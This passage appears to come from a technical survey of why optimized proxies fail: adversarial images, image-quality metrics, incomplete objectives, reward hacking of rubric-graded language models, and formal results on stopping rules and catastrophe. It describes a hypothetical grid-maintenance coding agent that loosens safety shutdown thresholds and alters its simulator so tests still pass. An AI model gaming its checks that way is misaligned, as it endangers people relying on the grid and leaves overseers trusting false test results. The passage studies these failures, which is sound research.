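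For original images, the evidence is empirical. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the formula's predictions. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and the search found one at 0.189. However, a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the prediction for one kind of error can't be used for others. Adversarial training also weakens the relationship. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes better than an ordinary one but was no more accurate in noise.

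This is a rare case in which random sampling predicts how far an optimizer must go before the proxy fails. The prediction worked because the researchers could sample around a known starting point and assume that noise left the correct label unchanged. The result also complicates the idea that a proxy is accurate "near" its data, because a change of 0.23 in the worst direction is tiny in distance, but random noise would almost never produce it. Limiting how many pixels an optimizer may change, or by how much, is therefore different from limiting how improbable its output may be.

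### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

The errors described so far seem to occur where the training data didn't constrain the network enough. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that many of them come from patterns that do help predict the correct label.

They call any function f of the image a feature, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

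E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards features that predict the label, whether or not they stay predictive when the input changes slightly. A faint texture that usually accompanies cats is therefore as useful in training as whiskers, even if a change too small to see can reverse it.

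Their key experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such patterns. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target label, and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it that label. They then recorded the target as the correct label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabeled, because a picture of a dog with an invisible change may carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on this dataset alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

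With randomly chosen targets, the new network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. It should have learned nothing useful if the changes exploited only meaningless quirks of the first network. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong target, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible objects would then get nearly everything wrong on the normal test, but the new network still got 43.7% right. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about what each class looks like to a classifier.

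This account also explains why adversarial examples for one network often fool another, since networks trained on similar data pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered data. The types that learned more from it were fooled more often by the first network's adversarial examples. So if two proxies learned from the same kind of data, their agreement is weak evidence that a high score is deserved.

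Their result shows that relying on a fragile pattern makes the proxy score more accurate on ordinary images. It causes error only when someone changes the pattern without changing the object, so that the score no longer matches the true value. The training data constrained the network, but the pattern and the object nearly always occurred together, so the data didn't show which one people cared about. More photographs from the same source would leave the same ambiguity. Resolving it requires a different kind of information, such as examples of changes that should not affect the score, which adversarial training supplies.

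Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile patterns may not be the only cause. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in any deeper sense. The two accounts probably cover different cases. Fragile patterns explain well why small changes to real photographs fool a network, but they can't explain why a network is 93% confident that random static is a digit.

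### Image-quality metrics as targets

A classifier's score is an unusual proxy because attackers usually maximize it. Image-quality metrics are more typical, since engineers train systems to score well on them, hoping to produce better pictures. Such a metric compares a processed picture with the original to estimate how good the processed one would look to a person. Researchers normally judge a metric by how well it ranks pictures with standard kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression.

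In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested the metrics as optimization targets. In their first task, an algorithm started from random noise or a JPEG copy and adjusted the pixels to improve the score against the original image, so the ideal result was the original itself. Scores improved greatly on all 17 metrics. Optimizing a few of them recovered the original, but optimizing many of them produced pictures that looked worse than the JPEG copy.

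The metrics that recovered the original keep enough information about a picture that only the original gets a perfect score. Many others reduce a picture to a summary that very different pictures can share, and any picture with the same summary as the original gets a perfect score. For example, the metric GMSD measures how well the edges match at each point and then takes the standard deviation of the results. If a distortion is severe but equally severe everywhere, the standard deviation is zero, which counts as perfect. This flaw is visible in the formula, but ordinary damaged pictures rarely expose it.

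In the main experiment, Ding and colleagues trained a separate network with each of 11 metrics on each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, compression and increasing resolution. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric got the best average score on that metric, so the training worked as intended. Then 25 people compared the resulting pictures in pairs. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with human ratings on LIVE, a standard database of distorted pictures, and the share of human votes it agreed with on the networks' pictures, where random guessing would give 50%.

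| Metric | Correlation on LIVE | Noise removal | Blur removal | Resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSIM | 0.97 | 52% | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| VSI | 0.96 | 52% | 47% | 49% | 58% |
| GMSD | 0.95 | 42% | 45% | 47% | 57% |
| DISTS | 0.95 | 60% | 79% | 70% | 83% |
| LPIPS | 0.93 | 66% | 79% | 77% | 83% |

FSIM had the highest correlation on LIVE but was little better than chance on the optimized pictures. FSIM, VSI and GMSD all depend heavily on the strength of edges, and networks trained on them often produced ripples around edges that the metrics barely penalized. DISTS and LPIPS, which compare pictures using the internal features of a neural network, did much better on the optimized pictures. The same four researchers had designed DISTS. The LIVE correlations would not have predicted which metrics would do well on the optimized pictures.

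The experiment also gives some evidence that true value fell. Every network first trained on the average absolute difference between pixels, the simplest metric in the study. People preferred the results of that metric to those of many of the sophisticated ones, so switching to those metrics probably made the pictures worse than before.

Pixel difference predicts human ratings poorly, but its optimum is in the right place because only the original picture gets a perfect score. It isn't a good target for every task, though, because a network that must guess missing detail reduces its average pixel error by blurring. This is why DISTS and LPIPS did better on everything except noise removal. Still, a proxy's accuracy on ordinary inputs is separate from the quality of its optimum, and people usually test only its accuracy.

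### Letting proxies disagree

One way to test the second property is to search for inputs on which two proxies disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) did this with image classifiers. For two models A and B and two labels such as 3 and 7, the search started from random noise and adjusted the image to raise the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 3, one minus A's probability for 7, B's probability for 7, and one minus B's probability for 3. When the smallest number is high, A assigns a high probability to 3 and a low one to 7, while B does the reverse. At least one of them must be wrong, and the search needs no human judgment until the image is finished.

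They compared nine MNIST models, all trained on the same digits. Thirty people viewed 720 of these controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated the probability that each image contained each digit. When the search looked for images on which two standard classifiers disagreed, the results usually looked meaningless, so both models were wrong. This was true even of a classifier trained with many non-digit images. When one of the two was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like as well as how to tell them apart, people could nearly always read the digit, and it matched the generative model's output.

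A generative model predicted people's ratings best over all the images, but the standard classifiers predicted them better on the ordinary digits alone. In a second experiment, with seven CIFAR-10 models and 60 people, a hybrid model with a generative component was best overall, but a standard classifier was best on ordinary photographs. In both experiments, anyone choosing a proxy by its accuracy on ordinary inputs would have picked a model that was not the best overall.

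These results support Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that a model of what real images look like would be harder to fool. But generative training alone does not guarantee resistance to adversarial images, since one generative model that Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested mislabelled 97.5% of adversarial digits. In both of Golan and colleagues' experiments, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

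The method is useful to developers because it can find failures before anyone optimizes a product against the proxy, using a few hundred human judgments. It finds only failures that the two proxies don't share. If both have learned the same fragile pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues' results suggest they often will, they will give the same wrong answer and the search will miss it.

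## Third view: whatever the proxy omits is traded away

A proxy that covers only part of the goal can fail even without measurement error or extrapolation beyond its data, because the rest of the goal competes with that part for the same time, money or space. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, describes a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

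Economists had already studied a version of this problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, sought to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. Their explanation is that a bonus for measurable work draws effort away from tasks the employer can't measure.

### Two attributes and one budget

Suppose two goods share a budget, with amounts a and b such that a + b = 1, and their true value is √a + √b. The square roots give both goods diminishing returns, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The proxy is a, measured exactly.

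Moving a little of the budget from b to a gains 1/(2√a) per unit and loses 1/(2√b). The last column of the table shows the gain divided by the loss.

| a (proxy score) | b | True value | Gain from a ÷ loss from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

An organization that starts at a = 0.2 has too little a, so at first each unit it moves to a gains about twice as much true value as it loses. True value peaks at a = 0.5, returns to its starting level by a = 0.8, and is about a quarter below that level at a = 1.

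If past allocations were spread evenly between a = 0.1 and a = 0.3, the proxy's correlation with true value would be 0.99. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the correlation is zero, because swapping a and b leaves true value unchanged. The proxy measures a equally well everywhere, but it tracked true value in the past only because a was scarce, and optimization increases a until it is no longer scarce.

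The turning point is where a little more a is worth as much as a little more b. Finding it requires knowing what b is worth, which can't be learned from any record of a. If the organization starts at a = 0.5 or above, true value falls from the first step.

### The general model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends this to any number of attributes. It describes the state of the world, s, by L attributes that a person values, each with a lowest possible level. True value U(s) and a cost C(s) both rise with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. When C(s) = 0, raising one attribute therefore requires lowering another.

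The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those. An optimizer can move the world along any path of feasible states, as long as the proxy score approaches its highest possible value.

They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were not, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy score. Using that budget to increase a measured attribute would then raise the score, so the process could not have settled.

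This argument doesn't depend on any assumptions about true value, so it also applies to a proxy that measures nothing people value, as Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If people care only about x but measure y, and the two compete for resources, maximizing y drives x to its minimum, no matter how strongly x and y were correlated beforehand.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. True value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement leads to 7.07 of each and, if no attribute can go below zero, none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When they simulated the optimization from a start with high diversity and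 well-being, true value rose, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy measured.

The minimum may still be tolerable. In the square-root example, true value never drops below 1. If true value were log a + log b instead, it would still peak at a = 0.5, but it would fall without limit as b approached zero. So we can't tell from the location of the peak how bad the eventual outcome will be.

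Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition for unlimited loss. For every level of true value u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least as good as u, ignoring the lower limits on attributes, must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction either violates the resource constraint or makes the world worse than u. The condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy, when optimized, eventually brings true value down to any chosen u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

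Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this situation. To express both at once, they define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of extra cost:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The condition holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, each sensitivity shrinks steadily to zero as its attribute grows, and the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive level. Under these conditions, trades that are worthwhile at first eventually become harmful.

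### When the outcome is worse than doing nothing

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because, even when it holds, the predicted harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In Neth's example, true value is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25, while the best feasible value is about 6.64. Someone who started with 2 of each attribute still gains, because their true value was 4, but someone who started with 3 of each loses, because theirs was 6.

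It is too strong because it excludes any measure of true value that has a lower bound. A proxy can still make things worse even if there is a limit to how bad they can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

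Given the result that omitted attributes go to their minimum, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion it is used to prove. It is still useful because people can check it for a particular proxy by asking whether any gain in what they measure could make up for losing the omitted attribute entirely. In the square-root example, no gain could make up for that loss if someone spends the whole budget and gives something to both attributes, because their true value is already above 1.

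The answer changes if part of the budget starts out unused. From a = b = 0.2, true value is 0.89, so ending at a = 1 is an improvement. But an optimizer that spent the unused budget before taking anything from b would first reach a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, where true value is 1.34, and stopping there would be better than continuing to a = 1. Actual Balance compares only the end with the start, so a turning point in between can go undetected. Neth acknowledges that none of these results shows how soon a decline would begin.

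### Fixing the omitted attributes or changing the proxy

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to stop the optimizer from changing the omitted attributes. With those fixed, a suitable proxy equals true value in every state the optimizer can reach. But in the two-attribute example this forbids any change, because raising a requires lowering b. The optimizer has more room to act when some of the budget is unused or when it can trade several measured attributes against each other. In practice, the remedy also requires protecting attributes that nobody may have thought to list.

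The alternative is to change the proxy as the world changes. A person checks at regular intervals and either supplies a new proxy or switches the optimizer off. Regular checks alone don't guarantee safety, since the optimizer might destroy a lot of b for a tiny gain in a before the next check. The only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the optimizer off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume no waste, so that whatever the optimizer takes from omitted attributes goes to measured ones. Small enough steps then always raise true value if the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes. At a = 0.2, a is twice as sensitive as b and makes a good proxy. At a = 0.5, the two are equally sensitive, and the person should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with more attributes, a person can reach the best feasible state by always trading the least sensitive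 attribute for the most sensitive one while holding the others fixed.

Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and people use proxies because they can't. The objection seems right for the full procedure. Neth finds it more plausible to optimize until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, but even that is hard to tell when the harm is delayed or something else is changing true value at the same time.

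### Better data on the measured attributes

More accurate measurement helps when a proxy fails because of random error, and examples from the region the optimizer reaches help when it fails because of extrapolation. Neither kind of data solves the problem here if it covers only the measured attributes, because more observations of a would not show how valuable b is.

Training language models on rubrics tests this view. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the grader, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted total of the criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions with a grader that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts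 when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something undesirable.

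With a much less accurate grader, overall quality declined more than twice as much in both medicine and science. Accurate grading therefore removed part of the harm, but not the part that came from omissions. The evidence that omissions caused the remaining harm is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't add the missing criteria and retrain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal but argues that omission is not the main cause. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then sorted the same rubric criteria into groups, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss.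 Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing.

A weighted total lets easy criteria make up for hard ones. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

In the two-attribute example, this can happen even if the proxy omits nothing. Suppose a unit of b takes twice the resources of a unit of a, so that a + 2b = 1, and the proxy is a + b. The proxy is highest at a = 1 and b = 0, where true value is 1. The best allocation is a = 2/3 and b = 1/6, where true value is 1.22. The proxy includes both attributes but makes them interchangeable, so the optimizer produces only a, which takes fewer resources per unit.

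The regrouping result is good evidence that substitution contributes to the harm in medicine, because regrouping left the criteria unchanged. Substitution is less convincing as a general explanation, since regrouping recovered little in science and the ordinary weighted total produced no decline in writing. Even the best alternative reward in medicine left the model far below its untrained score on the physicians' criteria. The paper attributes part of this gap to unrequested material that the rubrics still reward.

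### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the reversal geometrically. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and receives a reward for each choice. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. They represent a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

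η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here γ is the discount per step. A policy's total expected reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in η. The possible values of η fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction earn more reward.

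Let θ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. From a random policy inside the polytope, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises the proxy fastest. If θ is below 90°, this also raises the true reward. But the path soon hits a face, for example because the frequency of some action has reached zero. From there it can only move along the face, in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

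Even in two dimensions, raising the proxy can lower the true reward. Let φ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the face, and let both reward vectors have length 1. Each unit of movement along the face raises the proxy by sin φ. If the true reward is tilted by an angle θ from the proxy towards the perpendicular, it changes by sin(φ − θ), which is negative when θ exceeds φ. With θ = 30° and φ = 40°, the proxy gains 0.64 per unit and the true reward gains 0.17. With the same θ and φ = 20°, the proxy still gains 0.34, but the true reward loses 0.17.

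Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. The faces the path reaches later are therefore more likely to turn it in a direction that lowers the true reward. The true reward begins to fall when a constraint changes the path's direction. Both rewards are linear here, so this decline doesn't depend on diminishing returns.

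To see how common such declines are, they generated small environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward, then optimized each proxy at increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

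The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Declines tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. The percentage has little meaning outside these environments, because it depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards and how many distant proxies they included. Still, the result shows that an imperfect proxy can often be fully optimized without this decline, at least when nobody has designed the environment to make the proxy fail.

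### A stopping rule based on the angle

The same geometry leads to a stopping rule. Suppose a developer doesn't know the true reward but knows that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. In the two-dimensional case, the true reward can start to fall only when φ drops below θ, which is when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ. The general rule is to stop before moving from policy A to policy B if

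( J(B) − J(A) ) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

where J is the total proxy reward and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction within the space of the polytope. Inside the polytope, steepest ascent gains exactly ‖R‖ per unit of distance. If the cosine of the angle is 0.99, the developer should stop once the gain falls below 14% of that initial rate. If the cosine is 0.9, the threshold is 44%.

The rule stops optimization just before the first step on which at least one reward function within θ of the proxy would fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, on a path of steepest ascent, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward. In their experiments, the rule prevented a decline in every case.

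It does so by stopping when a single candidate for the true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would continue to rise. Stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. In the random networks, the average loss was about 10%, but half the runs lost almost nothing. In the cliff environments, half the runs lost more than 42%. Since most proxies in the experiment would not have caused a decline anyway, the rule makes sense mainly where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

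Overestimating θ makes the rule stop too early but keeps it safe, while underestimating θ removes the guarantee, and in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by comparing the proxy with a more expensive evaluation, such as expert judgement. If the experts overlook the attribute that the proxy omits, the estimate can be too small.

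## Must every imperfect proxy fail under strong optimization?

Karwowski and colleagues' rule assumes that a developer has to stop optimizing the proxy at some point. Some researchers think developers must do so with any fixed proxy once the optimizer is capable enough. Others reply that a proxy can be wrong about every output and still be safe to maximize if its errors have the right form. Both sides have proofs, but the proofs make different assumptions about what the proxy's designer knows.

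### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that could never make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. One pair of policies ranked in opposite orders is enough. If there is no such pair, the functions are unhackable, and a search that keeps raising the proxy can't lower the true reward.

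One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room it counts.

That second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom half the time earns 1.5 on average under both rewards. The proxy now ranks the worse plan higher, so it is hackable.

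Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can randomize freely, a non-constant proxy and a non-constant true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. The geometry of the policy polytope gives a short proof for policies in its interior. Let p and t be the directions of the proxy and the true reward, each of length 1, with an angle θ between them. A step in the direction p − t changes the proxy in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true reward in proportion to cos θ − 1. Unless θ is zero, the proxy rises and the true reward falls. This also holds among policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, because even that small region has room for such a step.

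The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomize. If the true reward's direction is rotated gradually, the ranking of the policies stays the same until two of them tie. At that point the rotated reward does not reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable, but the tie means it is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding that the policies must not all lie on one line, because then any tie would make all of them tie.

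Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and therefore unsafe to optimize. Hackability follows from their theorem, but the danger doesn't, because hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, as they acknowledge. Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which a search for high proxy reward is unlikely to find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward function would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

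A hackable proxy can still have its maximum at the best state. In an example from Neth, true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can't exceed 5. The proxy is hackable because it ranks x = 0, y = 2 above x = 3, y = 1, although their true values are 4 and 5. But if neither attribute can go below zero, maximizing y leads to x = 0, y = 5, which also has the highest true value. Simulations by Karwowski and colleagues suggest that such cases aren't rare. Nearly all their proxies were hackable by this definition, yet most caused no decline in the true reward.

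*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what people fear, but it excludes cases where true reward rises and then falls but stays above the reference policy's level.

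### How much a safe proxy has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will do great harm under almost any fixed objective that rewards outcomes.

In their model, a designer has a true reward r* between −1 and 1 for each outcome and gives the agent a proxy r̂. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

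They define catastrophe using two baselines:

- Contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- Primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximizes a reward function that carries no information about the true one. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

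The argument concerns cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case.

The theorem gives the information that a proxy needs to avoid catastrophe. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

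I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

The left side is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, in bits. The KL term is the divergence between two coins that land heads with the given probabilities. Each outcome has an average chance, across environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. There are 1,000 possible environments, each of which allows a different set of outcomes. The designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, so the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in each set needs a good chance of being safe. Raising that chance from one in a million to one half takes about nine bits per set, or about 9,000 bits in total. A billion environments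 would take about nine billion bits. That is only about a gigabyte, but a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. The agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who noticed either trick could forbid it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. The researchers estimate that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

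This estimate seems to measure the information needed to describe an outcome fully, rather than the information needed to identify a safe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes 20 bits, however long its full description is. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of eight trillion were safe. That is conceivable if the outcomes include every possible string of log entries, since nearly all of those are gibberish, but a simple rule against gibberish would then supply most of the bits.

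The theorem excludes such rules by assuming that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Reward models are useful only because this assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with equal rewards within each group and independent rewards between groups. The bound then depends on how often an agent can reach some outcome in a given group. They argue that this is as rare as reaching a single outcome, because an agent that can reach one outcome can usually reach similar ones too.

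That is plausible for small groups but not for large ones. If "the grid runs normally for a year" were one group, a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the bound would shrink to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues could reply that this group isn't uniform, since in some of its outcomes the agent has disabled the safety sensors. So the force of the theorem depends on how finely people's values divide the possible outcomes, which nobody has measured. It is too early to conclude, as they do in their abstract, that the results apply to any objective from current industrial pipelines. They themselves note that systems deployed with frozen parameters aren't explicitly maximizing such an objective.

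They also claim that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Here the agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimization pressure. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

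The proof uses a proxy made of a little true reward and a lot of independent noise. At λ = 0, the expected true reward rises with λ at a rate proportional to the variance in true value among the uninformed policies, so a small amount of pressure helps. But the theorem doesn't apply to every proxy, and a developer can't use it to work out how large the gain is or where it ends.

### Errors that do no harm

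The simplest harmless error is a constant. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if the proxy score is the true value plus a constant c, the proxy still ranks outputs correctly even though every score is wrong. Best-of-n then picks the best of its n outputs, however large n is. Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows for this because the proxy and the true value are equivalent functions.

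Even a proxy that ranks some outputs wrongly can be safe to maximize. Let D be all the evidence available when someone chooses an output, and let each output's proxy score be its expected true value given that evidence:

U(y) = E[V(y) | D]

Suppose someone uses D to pick an output Y, by any rule and with any amount of search. Given D, the rule picks each output y with some probability that doesn't depend on anything else about the true values. Therefore

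E[V(Y) | D] = Σ P(Y = y | D) × E[V(y) | D] = Σ P(Y = y | D) × U(y) = E[U(Y) | D]

The expected true value of the chosen output equals its expected proxy score. The highest-scoring output is therefore the best choice given the evidence, and more search can't make the expected result worse. This holds for any number of outputs and any distribution of errors.

The heavy-tail theorems don't contradict this, because they concern raw scores. In the earlier example with Student's t error, an output that scored 5 was more likely to be good than one that scored 20, so someone who ranks outputs by their conditional means picks the one that scored 5.

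Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from symmetry. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out in expectation, and maximizing the proxy is the best policy. Anyone who still expects a bad outcome must know something more about the errors or the goal, and could use that knowledge to improve the proxy.

### The optimizer's curse

Most estimates are not conditional means. Analysts usually try to make them unbiased in the sense that an option's estimates average out to its true value. But the estimate for the option they choose tends to be too high, because picking the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated.

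Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the size of the effect for three options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their original 2006 paper had named the effect, but a simulation error made it look too small. If all three options are worth zero, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though no other choice would have been better. When the true values are evenly spaced, the disappointment shrinks as the gaps grow:

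| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Average disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that puts it at about 2 for 30 worthless options.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to turn the estimates into conditional means. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values, states how accurate the estimates are, applies Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by their posterior means. If all the options have the same normal prior and equally accurate estimates, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way to the prior mean. The ranking stays the same, but the winner's expected value is now realistic.

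The ranking can change if some estimates are more accurate than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box had an exact label of 50. Nine others each held 45 coins, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, which has a standard deviation of about 8. The highest of these labels was 60.

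The right choice depends on the prior. Suppose someone expects such boxes to hold 45 coins on average. If their prior has a standard deviation of 5, they should expect about 49 coins in the box labelled 60, and take the exact box instead. If it has a standard deviation of 10, they should expect 54 and take the box labelled 60. Someone can therefore follow the remedy correctly and still make the mistake.

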